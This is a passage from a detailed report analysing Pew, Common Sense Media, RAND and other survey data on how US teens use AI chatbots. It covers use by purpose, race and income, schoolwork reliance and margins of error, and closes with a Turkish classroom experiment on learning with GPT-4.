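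Phone records would still miss a lot of chatbot use. In the June survey, 44% of children who use AI said they do so on a school computer or tablet. AI companies' records cover every device but do not reliably identify teenagers, because people can use ChatGPT without an account and many children under 13 use chatbots that require users to be at least 13.

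## What teens use chatbots for

Pew asked the 894 teens who use chatbots, "Have you ever used artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" It then listed eight purposes in random order, and teens answered yes or no to each.

| Purpose | All teens | Teens who use chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Search for information | 57% | 89% |
| Get help with schoolwork | 54% | 85% |
| Fun or entertainment | 47% | 74% |
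| Summarize an article, book or video | 42% | 65% |
| Create or edit images or videos | 38% | 59% |
| Get news | 19% | 30% |
| Casual conversation | 16% | 25% |
| Get emotional support or advice | 12% | 18% |

Multiplying a figure in the last column by 64% gives the figure for all teens, as with the two shares for emotional support. For news, this is 30% × 64% = 19%.

Press summaries often describe Pew's figures for all teens as figures for chatbot users. *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*, from the California School Boards Association, reports that "of those who used chatbots", 48% had got help researching a topic for school. Pew's 48% is a share of all teens. Since 64% of teens use chatbots, the share among users is about 75% (48 / 64), so the article's readers would wrongly conclude that most users had never got this kind of help.

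*Pew*, a column in the newsletter curmudgucation that first ran in Forbes, makes the same mistake when it says that 8% of "White teen chatbot users" have turned to a chatbot for emotional support. The figure is 8% of all White teens. The column also says that educators found Pew's numbers very low, including the 54% of teens who use chatbots for schoolwork. The share among chatbot users is 85%, which might have surprised them less.

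### What an "ever used" question can show

A yes means that a teen has used a chatbot for that purpose at least once. The answers show what share of teens have ever used chatbots for each purpose, but not how often they do so, how much time they spend on it or which purpose matters most to them. Among the questions Pew has published, only those on schoolwork also cover the amount of use.

Information leads schoolwork by four percentage points among teens who use chatbots, but the order of the two is uncertain. If teens' answers to the two items were unrelated, the margin of error on that difference would also be about four points. It would be smaller if mostly the same teens said yes to both, but Pew does not publish the overlap. McClain and colleagues do not say which use is more common, only that the two "help top the list".

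The gap between the first five purposes and the last three is much too large to be due to chance. More than half of chatbot users have tried each of the first five, while fewer than a third have tried any one of the last three.

### The order in Common Sense Media's June survey

Common Sense Media asked a similar question in its June 2026 survey, but with answers ranging from "never" to "almost constantly". The results cover only children who use any kind of AI. The last column averages the results for ages 13 to 15 and 16 to 17, weighting each year of age equally.

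| Purpose | Ages 9 to 17, ever | Ages 9 to 17, at least weekly | Ages 13 to 17, ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment or just for fun | 89% | 50% | About 87% |
| Schoolwork or homework | 85% | 48% | About 92% |
| Creating images, videos, stories, music or apps | 75% | 35% | About 76% |
| Information or advice about health or body | 57% | 18% | About 66% |
| Advice on future or goals | 49% | 15% | About 58% |
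| Practicing conversations or social skills | 40% | 15% | About 44% |
| Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% | 13% | About 43% |

Among teens, schoolwork is the most common use, followed by fun and then creating things. Pew's results for the matching items are in the same order. Fun ranks ahead of schoolwork among all the children because of the 9- to 12-year-olds. Among those in this age group who use AI, 91% do so for fun and 74% for schoolwork.

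Common Sense Media's survey did not list searching for information, the most common purpose in Pew's survey, so it can't confirm which purpose is most common overall. It also did not list news or summaries.

The percentages are harder to compare. In the June survey, 87% of the teens who use AI had used it for fun. About 90% of teens in that survey use AI, so this is roughly 78% of all teens surveyed, compared with 47% in Pew's survey. Part of the gap is because the June survey's question also covered AI other than chatbots.

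The weekly figures show that many of the children counted by an "ever used" question are only occasional users. Of the children who use AI, 57% had asked it about their health or body, almost two-thirds as many as had used it for fun. But only 18% asked about health at least weekly, compared with 50% who used it for fun that often. Pew's figures for news and casual conversation may include many occasional users too.

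### Overlaps and gaps in the list

Teens could say yes to more than one of Pew's eight purposes. The percentages for chatbot users add up to 445%, so the average user said yes to four or five. At least 74% must have said yes to both information and schoolwork, because 11% had not used a chatbot for information and 15% had not used one for schoolwork.

A single conversation often fits several purposes. A teen who asks for a summary of a novel before an English test is summarizing a book, getting help with schoolwork and, arguably, searching for information. Pew did not tell teens how to sort such cases, so two teens who do the same thing could answer differently. Subtracting the schoolwork figure from the information figure therefore doesn't show how many teens use chatbots out of curiosity outside school.

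Schoolwork and personal use also overlap. Chatterjee interviewed Arjun Sharda, 15, who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK, and McKenzie Craig, 17, who has a chatbot put her tasks in order when she feels overwhelmed. Craig might tell Pew that this was help with schoolwork, or not count it under any of the eight purposes. The JED Foundation, a mental health group, instead asked students whether they used chatbots as companions or when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, which fits Craig's use well. Nearly two-thirds of the 5,500 students it surveyed, aged 9 to 17, used chatbots both in these ways and for schoolwork.

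Pew's list omits several uses. The biggest is probably health, since in the June survey about two-thirds of teens who use AI had asked it about their health or body. A teen could count such a question as searching for information, so Pew's survey may include many of these conversations without identifying their topic. Pew did ask adults about health a few months later. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 20% of all US adults use chatbots for medical advice and 20% for diet and fitness information.

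Coding is not on the list either. The June survey does not fill this gap, because it groups apps with images, stories and music.

Pew's list of uses also leaves out romance and role-play, though Pew names Character.ai as an example of a chatbot. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* found that about one in three teens had used companions for social interaction and relationships. That category combines romance and role-play with friendship, emotional support and conversation practice, so the figure does not show how common romance is. In Pew's survey, a teen with a chatbot boyfriend might have said yes to casual conversation, fun, emotional support or none of these.

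Pew asked about eight purposes and did not offer an "other" option, so the list misses some of what teens do with chatbots. Still, at least 89% of chatbot users said yes to one or more of the eight, since that many said yes to the first.

### News, images and fun

Pew's February 2026 survey of adults covers four of the purposes on the teens' list that are not about school or emotional support. Because a smaller share of adults use chatbots, the comparison is useful only among chatbot users. The last column therefore divides the adult percentages by 49%, the share of adults who use chatbots according to TechSpot's report of Pew's data.

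| Purpose | All teens | All adults | Teens who use chatbots | Adults who use chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for information | 57% | 42% | 89% | About 86% |
| Fun or entertainment | 47% | 25% | 74% | About 51% |
| Create or edit images or videos | 38% | 24% | 59% | About 49% |
| Get news | 19% | 13% | 30% | About 27% |

Among all teens and adults, including those who don't use chatbots, teens are more likely to use them for every purpose. Among chatbot users, teens and adults are almost equally likely to use them for information and news. Teens get more news from chatbots than adults do mainly because a larger share of teens use chatbots. Even among users, teens are more likely than adults to use chatbots for fun, by more than 20 percentage points.

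Some of the remaining difference between teens and adults may come from the wording, because Pew asked teens whether they had "ever used" a chatbot for each purpose, while its adult results are for people who "ever use" one.

Teens are more likely than young adults to use chatbots for fun. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 33% of all adults aged 18 to 29 use them this way, compared with 47% of teens. Among the same young adults, 54% use chatbots to search for information, 34% for images or videos and 15% for news, all within four points of the teens' figures.

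"Fun or entertainment" is a broad category that could include making up a story with a chatbot or asking it silly questions with friends. McClain and colleagues found that boys and girls generally use chatbots for similar tasks. In the June survey, though, 94% of boys who use AI had used it for fun, compared with 80% of girls who use AI. That survey's definition of AI covered more than chatbots, which may explain the difference if boys are keener on other AI tools.

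The item on images has a similar problem because it combines creating with editing. A teen who removed a stranger from a holiday photo and a teen who made a fake video of a classmate would both say yes, so the figure doesn't show, for example, how many teens make deepfakes.

News is the least common of these four uses, but mistakes may matter more there. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reported on 7 December that this share had risen slightly since 2025. It also reported that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. Pew's published questions for teens do not cover accuracy. They also do not define news, so a football score may count. In Common Sense Media's June survey, 58% of teens said their school or a teacher had talked to them that year about how to tell whether information from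 AI is accurate.

### Awareness and confidence

Of all teens, 56% have heard a lot about chatbots and 39% have heard a little. Since 64% use chatbots, at least 8% of all teens, or one in eight users, use them without having heard a lot about them. Perhaps these teens started using a chatbot because it was readily available, or perhaps they took "a lot" to mean following the news about AI.

Pew asked only teens who use chatbots how confident they are in their ability to use them.

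| Confidence | All teens | Teens who use chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely confident | 6% | 10% |
| Very confident | 20% | 31% |
| Somewhat confident | 31% | 49% |
| Not too confident | 6% | 9% |
| Not at all confident | 1% | 1% |
| Do not use chatbots | 36% | – |

Forty-one percent of teens who use chatbots are extremely or very confident, and they make up 26% of all teens. Nearly half of the other 74% don't use chatbots, and most of the rest are somewhat confident.

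These answers do not measure skill, because Pew did not test what teens can do. The question also does not define what being able to use a chatbot involves. Noticing that an answer is wrong can take far more skill than typing a question and getting a reply. A teen may feel very confident because they have never caught a chatbot in a mistake.

The June survey offers a rough check, because it asked children how much they know about how AI works and then had them judge statements about it as true or false. According to Common Sense Media, 35% of all the children correctly rejected the statement that AI can tell true things from false ones, as did 37% of those who said they know "a lot". Boys were more likely than girls to say they know a lot (25% compared with 15%), but no more likely to get the answers right.

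The test is limited because it measures knowledge of how AI works rather than skill in using it, and its statement about truth is debatable. Current chatbots can identify many false claims, though not reliably, so a child who has seen one correct a wrong date could reasonably answer "true". But the children who said they know a lot did only slightly better on another statement, that AI is responsible for the things it says. They rejected it 38% of the time, compared with 32% for all children.

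## Differences by race, household income and age

Black and Hispanic teens are more likely than White teens to use chatbots, and older teens are more likely to use them than younger ones. Use rises with household income, but the poorest teens rely most heavily on chatbots for schoolwork. The table gives figures from Faverio and Sidoti as shares of all teens in each group.

| Group of teens | Use any chatbot | Use ChatGPT | Use Character.ai |
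|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58% | 55% | 6% |
| Hispanic | 68% | 59% | 10% |
| Black | 69% | 65% | 16% |
| Ages 13 to 14 | 57% | 51% | 7% |
| Ages 15 to 17 | 68% | 64% | 10% |
| Household income under $30,000 | 56% | 48% | 15% |
| Household income $30,000 to $74,999 | 60% | 53% | 13% |
| Household income $75,000 or more | 66% | 62% | 7% |

Among all 15- to 17-year-olds, 31% use chatbots daily, compared with 24% of 13- and 14-year-olds, mostly because more of the older teens use chatbots at all (68% vs. 57%). Among users, the daily shares are about 46% (31 / 68) and 42% (24 / 57). The racial gap, by contrast, remains wide among users. Daily use is 35% among all Black teens, 33% among Hispanic teens and 22% among White teens. Among users, it is about half for Black and Hispanic teens and 38% for White teens.

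McClain and colleagues do not report how teens' uses of chatbots differ by age. *Teens and the AI Future* (2026), a survey of 3,000 students aged 13 to 18 by the careers nonprofit Britebound, suggests that personal use does not rise steadily with age. Among teens who use AI in their personal lives, 29% of those in 7th and 8th grade use it for advice, compared with 45% in 9th and 10th grade and 39% in 11th and 12th.

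### Poorer teens use chatbots less but rely on them more

In households with incomes under $30,000, 20% of all teens do all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots' help, according to McClain and colleagues. The share is 15% in the middle income group and 7% in households earning $75,000 or more. The poorest group also has the most non-users, so the shares among users alone are further apart:

- under $30,000: 20% / 56% = about 36%
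- $30,000 to $74,999: 15% / 60% = 25%
- $75,000 or more: 7% / 66% = about 11%

Among all teens, those in the poorest group are nearly three times as likely as those in the richest to rely on chatbots this heavily. Among teens who use chatbots, they are more than three times as likely, so the figures for all teens understate the difference between the two groups of users.

The 36% figure is rough because it is based on few teens. Its margin of error is about 10 percentage points, compared with about three for the 11% figure, but the two ranges are still far apart.

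Some of the gap could arise because teens in poorer households who would use chatbots only casually have not yet started, but this can't explain much of it. If 66% of the poorest teens used chatbots, as in the richest group, and none of the extra users relied on them heavily, 30% of users would still do so (20 / 66).

Like heavy schoolwork use, use of the companion app Character.ai is more common among poorer teens. About 27% of chatbot users among the poorest teens use it (15 / 56), compared with 11% among the richest (7 / 66). ChatGPT is more popular among richer teens. Character.ai's later ban on open-ended chat for minors therefore affected a larger share of teens in poorer households.

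### What Black, Hispanic and White teens use chatbots for

The first three columns of figures are Pew's percentages of all teens in each group. The last three are those percentages divided by the share of the group that uses chatbots, so they are approximate.

| | All Black teens | All Hispanic teens | All White teens | Black users | Hispanic users | White users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for information | 61% | 61% | 52% | 88% | 90% | 90% |
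| Get help with schoolwork | 60% | 62% | 49% | 87% | 91% | 84% |
| Fun or entertainment | 51% | 49% | 44% | 74% | 72% | 76% |
| Summarize an article, book or video | 50% | 45% | 37% | 72% | 66% | 64% |
| Create or edit images or videos | 47% | 42% | 33% | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Get news | 29% | 20% | 15% | 42% | 29% | 26% |
| Casual conversation | 22% | 18% | 14% | 32% | 26% | 24% |
| Get emotional support or advice | 21% | 13% | 8% | 30% | 19% | 14% |
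| Do all or most schoolwork with chatbots | 18% | 16% | 6% | 26% | 24% | 10% |
| Find chatbots extremely or very helpful for schoolwork | 38% | 32% | 22% | 55% | 47% | 38% |

Black, Hispanic and White teens who use chatbots are about equally likely to use them for information, schoolwork and fun. Among all teens, Black and Hispanic teens are more likely than White teens to have used chatbots for information and schoolwork, mainly because more of them use chatbots.

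That is not enough to explain the differences in emotional support or heavy schoolwork use. Black users are about twice as likely as White users to have turned to a chatbot for emotional support, and Black and Hispanic users are more than twice as likely as White users to do most of their schoolwork with one. TheGrio (2026) wrongly applies the 21% figure for emotional support to Black teens aged 15 to 17, when it covers all Black teens in the survey, from age 13 up.

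Differences in who uses chatbots don't fully explain the difference in how helpful teens find them. Pew asked only teens who had used chatbots for schoolwork to rate their helpfulness. Of these, about 63% of Black teens (38 / 60), 52% of Hispanic teens and 45% of White teens found them extremely or very helpful. Among all teens, 37% of Black teens are extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, compared with 26% of Hispanic and 23% of White teens.

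### Testing whether two groups differ

Chance in sampling can produce a gap between two groups even if none exists in the population. The figures for emotional support (21% of Black teens and 8% of White teens) illustrate how to check for this. Pew's published margins of error, 7.8 points for Black teens and 4.9 points for White teens, apply to results near 50%. For another proportion p, the margin is the published one multiplied by 2 × √(p × (1 − p)).

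1. For Black teens, the margin at 21% is 7.8 × 2 × √(0.21 × 0.79) = 6.4 points.
2. For White teens, the margin at 8% is 4.9 × 2 × √(0.08 × 0.92) = 2.7 points.
3. The margin for the difference is √(6.4² + 2.7²) = 6.9 points.
4. The actual difference is 13 points, well above 6.9, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The true gap probably lies between 6 and 20 points. Step 3 adds the squares of the margins rather than the margins themselves because the two results are unlikely to both be far off in opposite directions.

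By the same test, the gap between Black and White teens in using chatbots for fun or entertainment is not statistically significant. Black teens are at 51% and White teens at 44%, a gap of seven points, but the margin of error for the difference is 9.2 points. The true figure could be anything from 16 points higher among Black teens to two points higher among White teens. McClain and colleagues say that fun is the only purpose with no statistical differences by race or ethnicity. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Racial Differences in How Teens Use AI Chatbots* nevertheless lists it among the things Black and Hispanic teens are more likely to do.

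Some of these gaps are only slightly larger than their margins of error. The gap between Black and Hispanic teens in using chatbots for emotional support is eight points with a margin of 7.6, so rounding alone could change whether it exceeds the margin. The poorest teens are 10 points less likely than the richest to use chatbots, but the margin is 8.8 points, so the true gap could be as small as one point. It is much more certain that poorer teens are more likely to use chatbots heavily for schoolwork, because that gap is 13 points with a margin of 6.7.

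### Could income or age explain the racial gaps?

Pew did not publish a comparison of Black, Hispanic and White teens with similar household incomes. Its sample is too small for a simple breakdown by both race and income. If Pew split the 279 Black teens evenly into three income groups, each group's margin of error would be about 13 or 14 points. A statistical model that included both race and income would make better use of the data.

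Michelle Faverio, who co-wrote the December report, called the racial differences in chatbot use "striking" but said "it's tough to speculate" about the reasons (Silberling, 2025, *Three in ten U.S. teens use AI chatbots every day*).

Pew's figures make income an unlikely explanation for the higher overall use of chatbots among Black and Hispanic teens. Their families have lower incomes on average than White families, and poorer teens use chatbots less, so income differences should make their use lower than White teens' use.

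Income could explain part of the gap between Black and White teens in heavy chatbot use for schoolwork, but probably not most of it. Suppose that 25% of Black teens live in the poorest group of households, 30% in the middle group and 45% in the richest, compared with 8%, 17% and 75% of White teens. If only income mattered, Pew's figures for the three income groups would give 12.7% heavy users among Black teens and 9.4% among White teens, a gap of about three points. The actual gap is 12 points.

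Age explains even less of the difference between racial groups. If one group had 10 percentage points more teens aged 15 to 17 than another, the 11-point gap in use between older and younger teens would raise that group's overall use by only about one point. Pew also weighted the sample by age.

### Tutors, online habits and school rules

José Luis Vilson, who runs the education nonprofit EduColor, told Word In Black (2026) that White and affluent students have more access to tutoring, while others turn to a chatbot. TheGrio similarly points to overcrowded classrooms and a lack of support. Neither article offers data linking these conditions to teens' chatbot use.

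Common Sense Media results reported by Education Week (2026) give the idea some indirect support. They show that teens who get stuck on schoolwork prefer to work it out alone or ask a teacher, parent or friend before they turn to AI. If AI is a fallback, teens with fewer people to ask should use it more. This would fit poorer teens' heavy use of chatbots for schoolwork, but it wouldn't explain why Black teens are more likely to get news from chatbots.

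Pew found that similar shares of White (11%), Black (13%) and Hispanic teens (11%) had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023, but by 2024 the shares were 22%, 31% and 31%, according to the passage quoted in beSpacific's *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork*. This seems to count against access to tutors as an explanation, since that access surely did not change that much in a year. But so few teens used ChatGPT in 2023 that even a real difference would have been hard to detect. If Black teens had been ahead by the same ratio as in 2024, the gap would have been only four or five points.

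More evidence supports general online habits as an explanation. Faverio noted that Black and Hispanic teens also use TikTok, YouTube and Instagram more than White teens do. In the same survey, 55% of Black teens and 52% of Hispanic teens said they were online almost constantly, compared with 27% of White teens. Teens who are online more have more chances to come across a chatbot, such as Meta AI in Instagram.

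Teens in the poorest households are more likely than those in the richest to be online almost constantly (54% compared with 35%), but less likely to use chatbots, so online habits don't explain the income pattern. Pew also doesn't report whether the individual teens who are online most are the ones who use chatbots most.

The psychologist Brian Stone, quoted in the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder, said that AI is reaching some schools and teachers but not others. Using a survey of Advanced Placement teachers, the College Board, which runs the SAT, found that public high schools with many students eligible for free or reduced-price lunch were 13 percentage points more likely than those with few to have no policy on students' AI use (Adair, Congiusta and colleagues, 2025, *Variation in High School Student, Parent, and Teacher Attitudes*).

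Students at schools without an AI policy do not necessarily use AI more. Private schools are more likely than public schools to have a policy and to permit AI, and Britebound found that their students use it more. It also found that over two in five teens whose teachers strictly forbid AI still use it for schoolwork, mostly to get answers. Perhaps less encouragement at school leads to fewer users but more reliance on chatbots for answers, which would match Pew's pattern by income. Britebound warns that its results show associations, not causes, and it did not measure the share of schoolwork that teens do with AI.

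McBain, Cantor and colleagues, whose RAND survey appears below, suggest that older teens may be more likely to seek mental health advice from AI because they have more access to smartphones and less parental supervision. They did not test these explanations.

### What other surveys found

Adair and colleagues combined surveys of about 2,400 high school students from January to May 2025. They found that 65% of Black and Hispanic students used AI for schoolwork often or sometimes, compared with 55% of White students. Use also tended to rise with parents' education. The difference by race matches Pew's, and the pattern by parents' education matches Pew's pattern by household income, but the College Board reported race and education separately.

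Britebound found the opposite racial order from Pew, with 69% of White, 65% of Hispanic and 61% of Black teens using AI at least a few times a week. These appear to be shares of teens who use AI, since about two-thirds of all AI users in the survey use it that often. Britebound suggests that surveys may disagree because of differences in question wording, samples and timing. Timing is unlikely to explain this disagreement, because Britebound began its survey in October 2025, as Pew was finishing. Britebound asked about "AI tools" in general. It used demographic quotas to build its sample, while Pew drew on a panel recruited at random.

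*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) looked at students at Middlebury, a selective US college, who share the same campus and college rules. It found that 92% of Black students used AI, compared with 80% of White and 78% of Hispanic students. The gap between Black and White students resembles Pew's, but Hispanic students were no more likely than White students to use AI. The students are older than Pew's teens and got into a selective college, so the results are weak evidence about teens in general.

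A RAND study has come closest to separating race from family background. For *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 and used a statistical model that included race and parents' education, but not income. They found no significant racial difference in who sought advice from AI when sad, angry or nervous. Among those who did, Black respondents were less likely than White respondents to find the advice helpful.

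A second RAND survey also did not find the racial gap that Pew found in emotional support. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 people of the same ages in November 2025. The odds of ever having asked a chatbot for mental health advice (the share who had divided by the share who had not) were 0.79 times as high for Black respondents as for White respondents, with a plausible range of 0.40 to 1.55. Pew's figures of 21% for Black teens and 8% for White teens give an odds ratio of about 3.1, well outside that range.

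The two results are not directly comparable. RAND included young adults, asked about advice when feeling "sad, angry, nervous, or stressed", and adjusted for several traits, such as age and region, but not for income or parents' education. Its sample also had only 94 Black respondents. Among respondents who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, Black respondents were more likely than White respondents to do so at least monthly, but only 16 of these users were Black.

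## How much schoolwork teens do with chatbots

Pew found that 54% of US teens have used a chatbot to get help with schoolwork. It asked the 766 respondents in this group how much of their schoolwork they do "with the help of" chatbots, how helpful chatbots have been for completing it, and whether they have used chatbots for three particular tasks. The topline in McClain and colleagues gives the answers as percentages of this group and of all teens.

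| Schoolwork done with chatbots' help | All teens | Teens who have used chatbots for schoolwork |
|---|---|---|
| All or almost all | 3% | 5% |
| Most | 7% | 14% |
| Some | 21% | 39% |
| A little | 23% | 42% |
| None | 45% | – |

The 45% consists of the 36% who do not use chatbots and another 9% who use them but have never done so for schoolwork.

Ten percent of all teens, with a margin of error of about two percentage points, do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. They are 19% of the teens who have used chatbots for schoolwork. The rest of that group answered "some" or "a little".

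Research is the most common of the three tasks.

| Task | All teens | Teens who have used chatbots for schoolwork |
|---|---|---|
| Researching a topic | 48% | 89% |
| Solving a math problem | 43% | 79% |
| Editing something they wrote | 35% | 64% |

At least 68% of these teens must have used chatbots for both research and math (89% + 79% − 100%). The list of tasks does not include having a chatbot write an essay, which is probably what worries English teachers most. Pew has held back one other question from this part of the survey, which may have been about essays.

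Of all teens, 26% said chatbots had been extremely or very helpful for completing their schoolwork, 25% said somewhat helpful, and 3% said they were of little or no help. Among those who have used them for schoolwork, 47% said extremely or very helpful and 46% said somewhat helpful. Pew asked about *completing* schoolwork, so a student who learned nothing could still rate a chatbot extremely helpful because it supplied every answer on a worksheet.

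### What "with the help of" leaves open

A student who asks ChatGPT for a hint on nearly every math problem and then solves it herself could truthfully say that she does almost all of her math with a chatbot's help. A classmate who does most of his assignments alone, but once a month hands in an essay that ChatGPT wrote, would say "a little". By Pew's measure, she is the heavier user, although she does more of her own thinking.

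Some of the 10% may use a chatbot as a tutor, and some of the 44% who answered "some" or "a little" have probably copied answers, so the 10% figure doesn't measure how many teens have a chatbot do their schoolwork for them.

Pew also let teens decide what "how much" meant. They could count assignments or hours. They could also answer for the previous school year or the current one, which was only weeks old when Pew began its interviews. The questions about specific tasks help only a little. Students need a draft of their own before a chatbot can edit something they wrote, but "solving a math problem" could mean getting a hint or copying the answer.

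### How many teens get answers from AI

Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era*, released in August 2026, separates the two kinds of help. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,017 teens aged 13 to 17 from 30 April to 14 May that year. It recruited 682 from its own probability panel and 335 from an opt-in panel, then weighted the results to reduce possible bias from the opt-in respondents. The margin of error is 4.3 percentage points.

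Seven in ten teens said they use AI tools for schoolwork, in class or at home. NORC asked these teens how they use the tools and let them choose more than one answer. The last column of the table shows each result multiplied by 70%, which gives the share of all teens.

| Way of using AI for schoolwork | Teens who use AI for schoolwork | All teens |
|---|---|---|
| **Get an answer (any of the next three)** | 63% | About 44% |
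| Fix or improve the answer based on what they know | 35% | About 25% |
| Rewrite the answer to sound like them | 31% | About 22% |
| Use the answer as it is | 25% | About 18% |
| **Get help without a direct answer (any of the next three)** | 77% | About 54% |
| Get ideas or work out how to start | 45% | About 32% |
| Check an answer after finishing | 43% | About 30% |
| Get feedback on an answer they wrote first | 40% | About 28% |

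Of teens who use AI for schoolwork, 63% sometimes get an answer from it and 77% sometimes get help without one, so at least 40% must do both. Because of this overlap, it makes little sense to sort teens into copiers and learners.

The press release has a harsher headline, *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026). The release counts all 63% as offloading critical thinking, including teens who correct the AI's answer using what they know. The survey did not measure critical thinking, and the full report warns against the "simple story" that teens usually want AI to do their work for them. The 25% who use an answer as is are a stronger reason for concern, though this figure doesn't show how often they do it.

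NORC's 70% is well above Pew's 54%, but much of the gap may come from how NORC defined AI. It asked about any website or app that simulates human intelligence, which includes writing assistants such as Grammarly. Of the teens who use AI for schoolwork, 68% use general tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. That is about 48% of all teens, slightly fewer than in Pew's survey. Some of the others use AI tutors or research tools that also work like chatbots, so the NORC figure most comparable with Pew's is between 48% and 70%.

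Only 10% of teens in the August survey said they usually turn to an AI app or tool first when they are stuck on schoolwork. According to *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (Prothero, 2026), nearly a quarter of 9- to 17-year-olds in Common Sense Media's June survey would turn to a chatbot before an adult. Most would not, although the article's title seems to suggest otherwise.

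### Pew's earlier questions about ChatGPT

When Pew asked teens about AI and schoolwork in 2023 and 2024, it asked only about ChatGPT: "Have you ever used ChatGPT to help with your schoolwork?" The figures for those years come from the topline that Pew Research Center (2025) published with the 2024 survey.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | Any AI chatbot |
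| Teens who got the question | Had heard of ChatGPT | Had heard of ChatGPT | Use chatbots |
| Yes, among those teens | 19% | 34% | 85% |
| Yes, among all teens | 13% | 26% | 54% |

Pew used the same wording and filter in 2023 and 2024, so the figures for those years are comparable. The share of teens who used ChatGPT for schoolwork doubled in a year to 26%. Only a small part of that increase came from growth in the share who had heard of ChatGPT, which rose from 67% to 79%. If teens who had heard of it had still used it for schoolwork at the 2023 rate of 19%, the 2024 figure would have been 15% of all teens (19% × 79%).

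The 54% isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures. A teen who used only Gemini for homework would have answered no in 2024 and yes in 2025, which makes the increase look too large. The 2025 filter has the opposite effect, because a teen who once got help with an essay but doesn't "ever use" chatbots now wouldn't have been asked about schoolwork. Pew also changed the format, from a single question about schoolwork to one item in a list of eight uses.

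The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) correctly explained that the earlier survey had asked specifically about ChatGPT. Small (2026), in *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'*, missed this change and called the 54% of teens who use chatbots for schoolwork "double the rate from just one year ago".

Even so, the use of ChatGPT for schoolwork almost certainly grew after 2024. In the 2025 survey, only 5% of all teens used chatbots but not ChatGPT. Even if all of them used chatbots for schoolwork, that leaves 49% of all teens who used ChatGPT and got help with schoolwork from some chatbot. The ChatGPT figure could have stayed at 26% only if nearly half of that 49% used ChatGPT for other things and a different chatbot for school, which is hard to believe.

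In 2023 and 2024, Pew also asked teens who had heard of ChatGPT which uses were acceptable for students. Their views hardly changed while use grew. The share who accepted it for researching new topics went from 69% to 68%, for solving math problems from 39% to 37%, and for writing essays from 20% to 23%. Among all teens, 29% found it acceptable for math in 2024, and 43% said in 2025 that they had used a chatbot for math. These two surveys interviewed different teens, and opinions may have changed in between, but some teens probably use chatbots for math without being sure that they should.

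### RAND's homework surveys

RAND has a better measure of recent growth because it asked about AI use for homework twice in 2025. Schwartz and Diliberti's *More Students Use AI for Homework* (2026) used RAND's American Youth Panel, which covers people aged 12 to 29. According to MeriTalk's *AI Use for Homework Jumps, Schools Urged to Clarify Rules* (2026), the share of middle school, high school and college students who use AI for homework rose from 48% in May to 62% in December, when the survey had 1,214 respondents. K-12 Dive reported a rise from 49% to 63% among high school students. Pew's 54%, from September and October, falls between the two high school figures, although Pew asked only about chatbots and included middle schoolers.

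In November 2026, the same researchers published *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More and Encourage Their Children to Do the Same*, based on surveys of about 1,800 teens aged 12 to 18 and 1,000 parents. They found that AI use was still growing fast in both groups. They also argue that richer parents' habits and encouragement are contributing to an income gap in teens' use of AI for school. In Pew's survey, however, poorer teens relied on chatbots most heavily.

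Students became more worried about AI as their use of it grew. In RAND's December survey, 67% of students said that greater use of AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking, up from 54% ten months earlier. The California School Boards Association's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework* puts the share at 78% among students who don't use AI for schoolwork, which implies that about 60% of those who do use it hold the same view.

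### Whether the help leads to learning

Teens report mixed effects on their learning. In Common Sense Media's August survey, 66% of those who use AI for schoolwork agreed that it helps them understand the work, "not just finish it faster". But 39% felt they were missing out on learning when they used AI to complete assignments, and 38% said they come up with fewer ideas of their own because AI is available.

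These answers can't settle whether chatbots help or harm learning. A student can follow a worked solution, think she understands it, and still be unable to solve a similar problem the next day. Students can also believe chatbots are harming them when they aren't. Schwartz told Education Week that believing AI harms your critical thinking "isn't proof that it's harming your critical thinking", though she added that a handful of studies show it functioning as a crutch.

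Comparing the grades of teens who use AI with those of teens who don't would not help much either, because the two groups already differ. Prothero reports that among children who use AI, 55% of those who find math hard use it weekly for schoolwork, compared with 46% of those who don't. Teens who use AI might therefore have lower grades even if it did them no harm. For a fair test, researchers have to choose at random who gets the AI and then examine everyone without it.

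### The Turkish experiment

The best-known test of this kind is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised math in sessions that covered about 15% of the curriculum in three grades. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions meant to protect learning. A control group practised without AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

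*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that during practice, GPT Base students did 48% better than the control group and GPT Tutor students did 127% better. On the exam, GPT Base students did 17% worse than students who had never had access to AI. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed this harm. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had tried to use GPT Base as a "crutch".

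*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports a sample of 839 students and gives the exam results in standard deviations, which measure how far scores typically spread around the average. The GPT Base group scored 0.19 standard deviations below the control group. A drop of that size would move a student from the middle of the control group to ahead of only about 42% of it. The GPT Tutor group scored 0.01 below, which is practically no difference.

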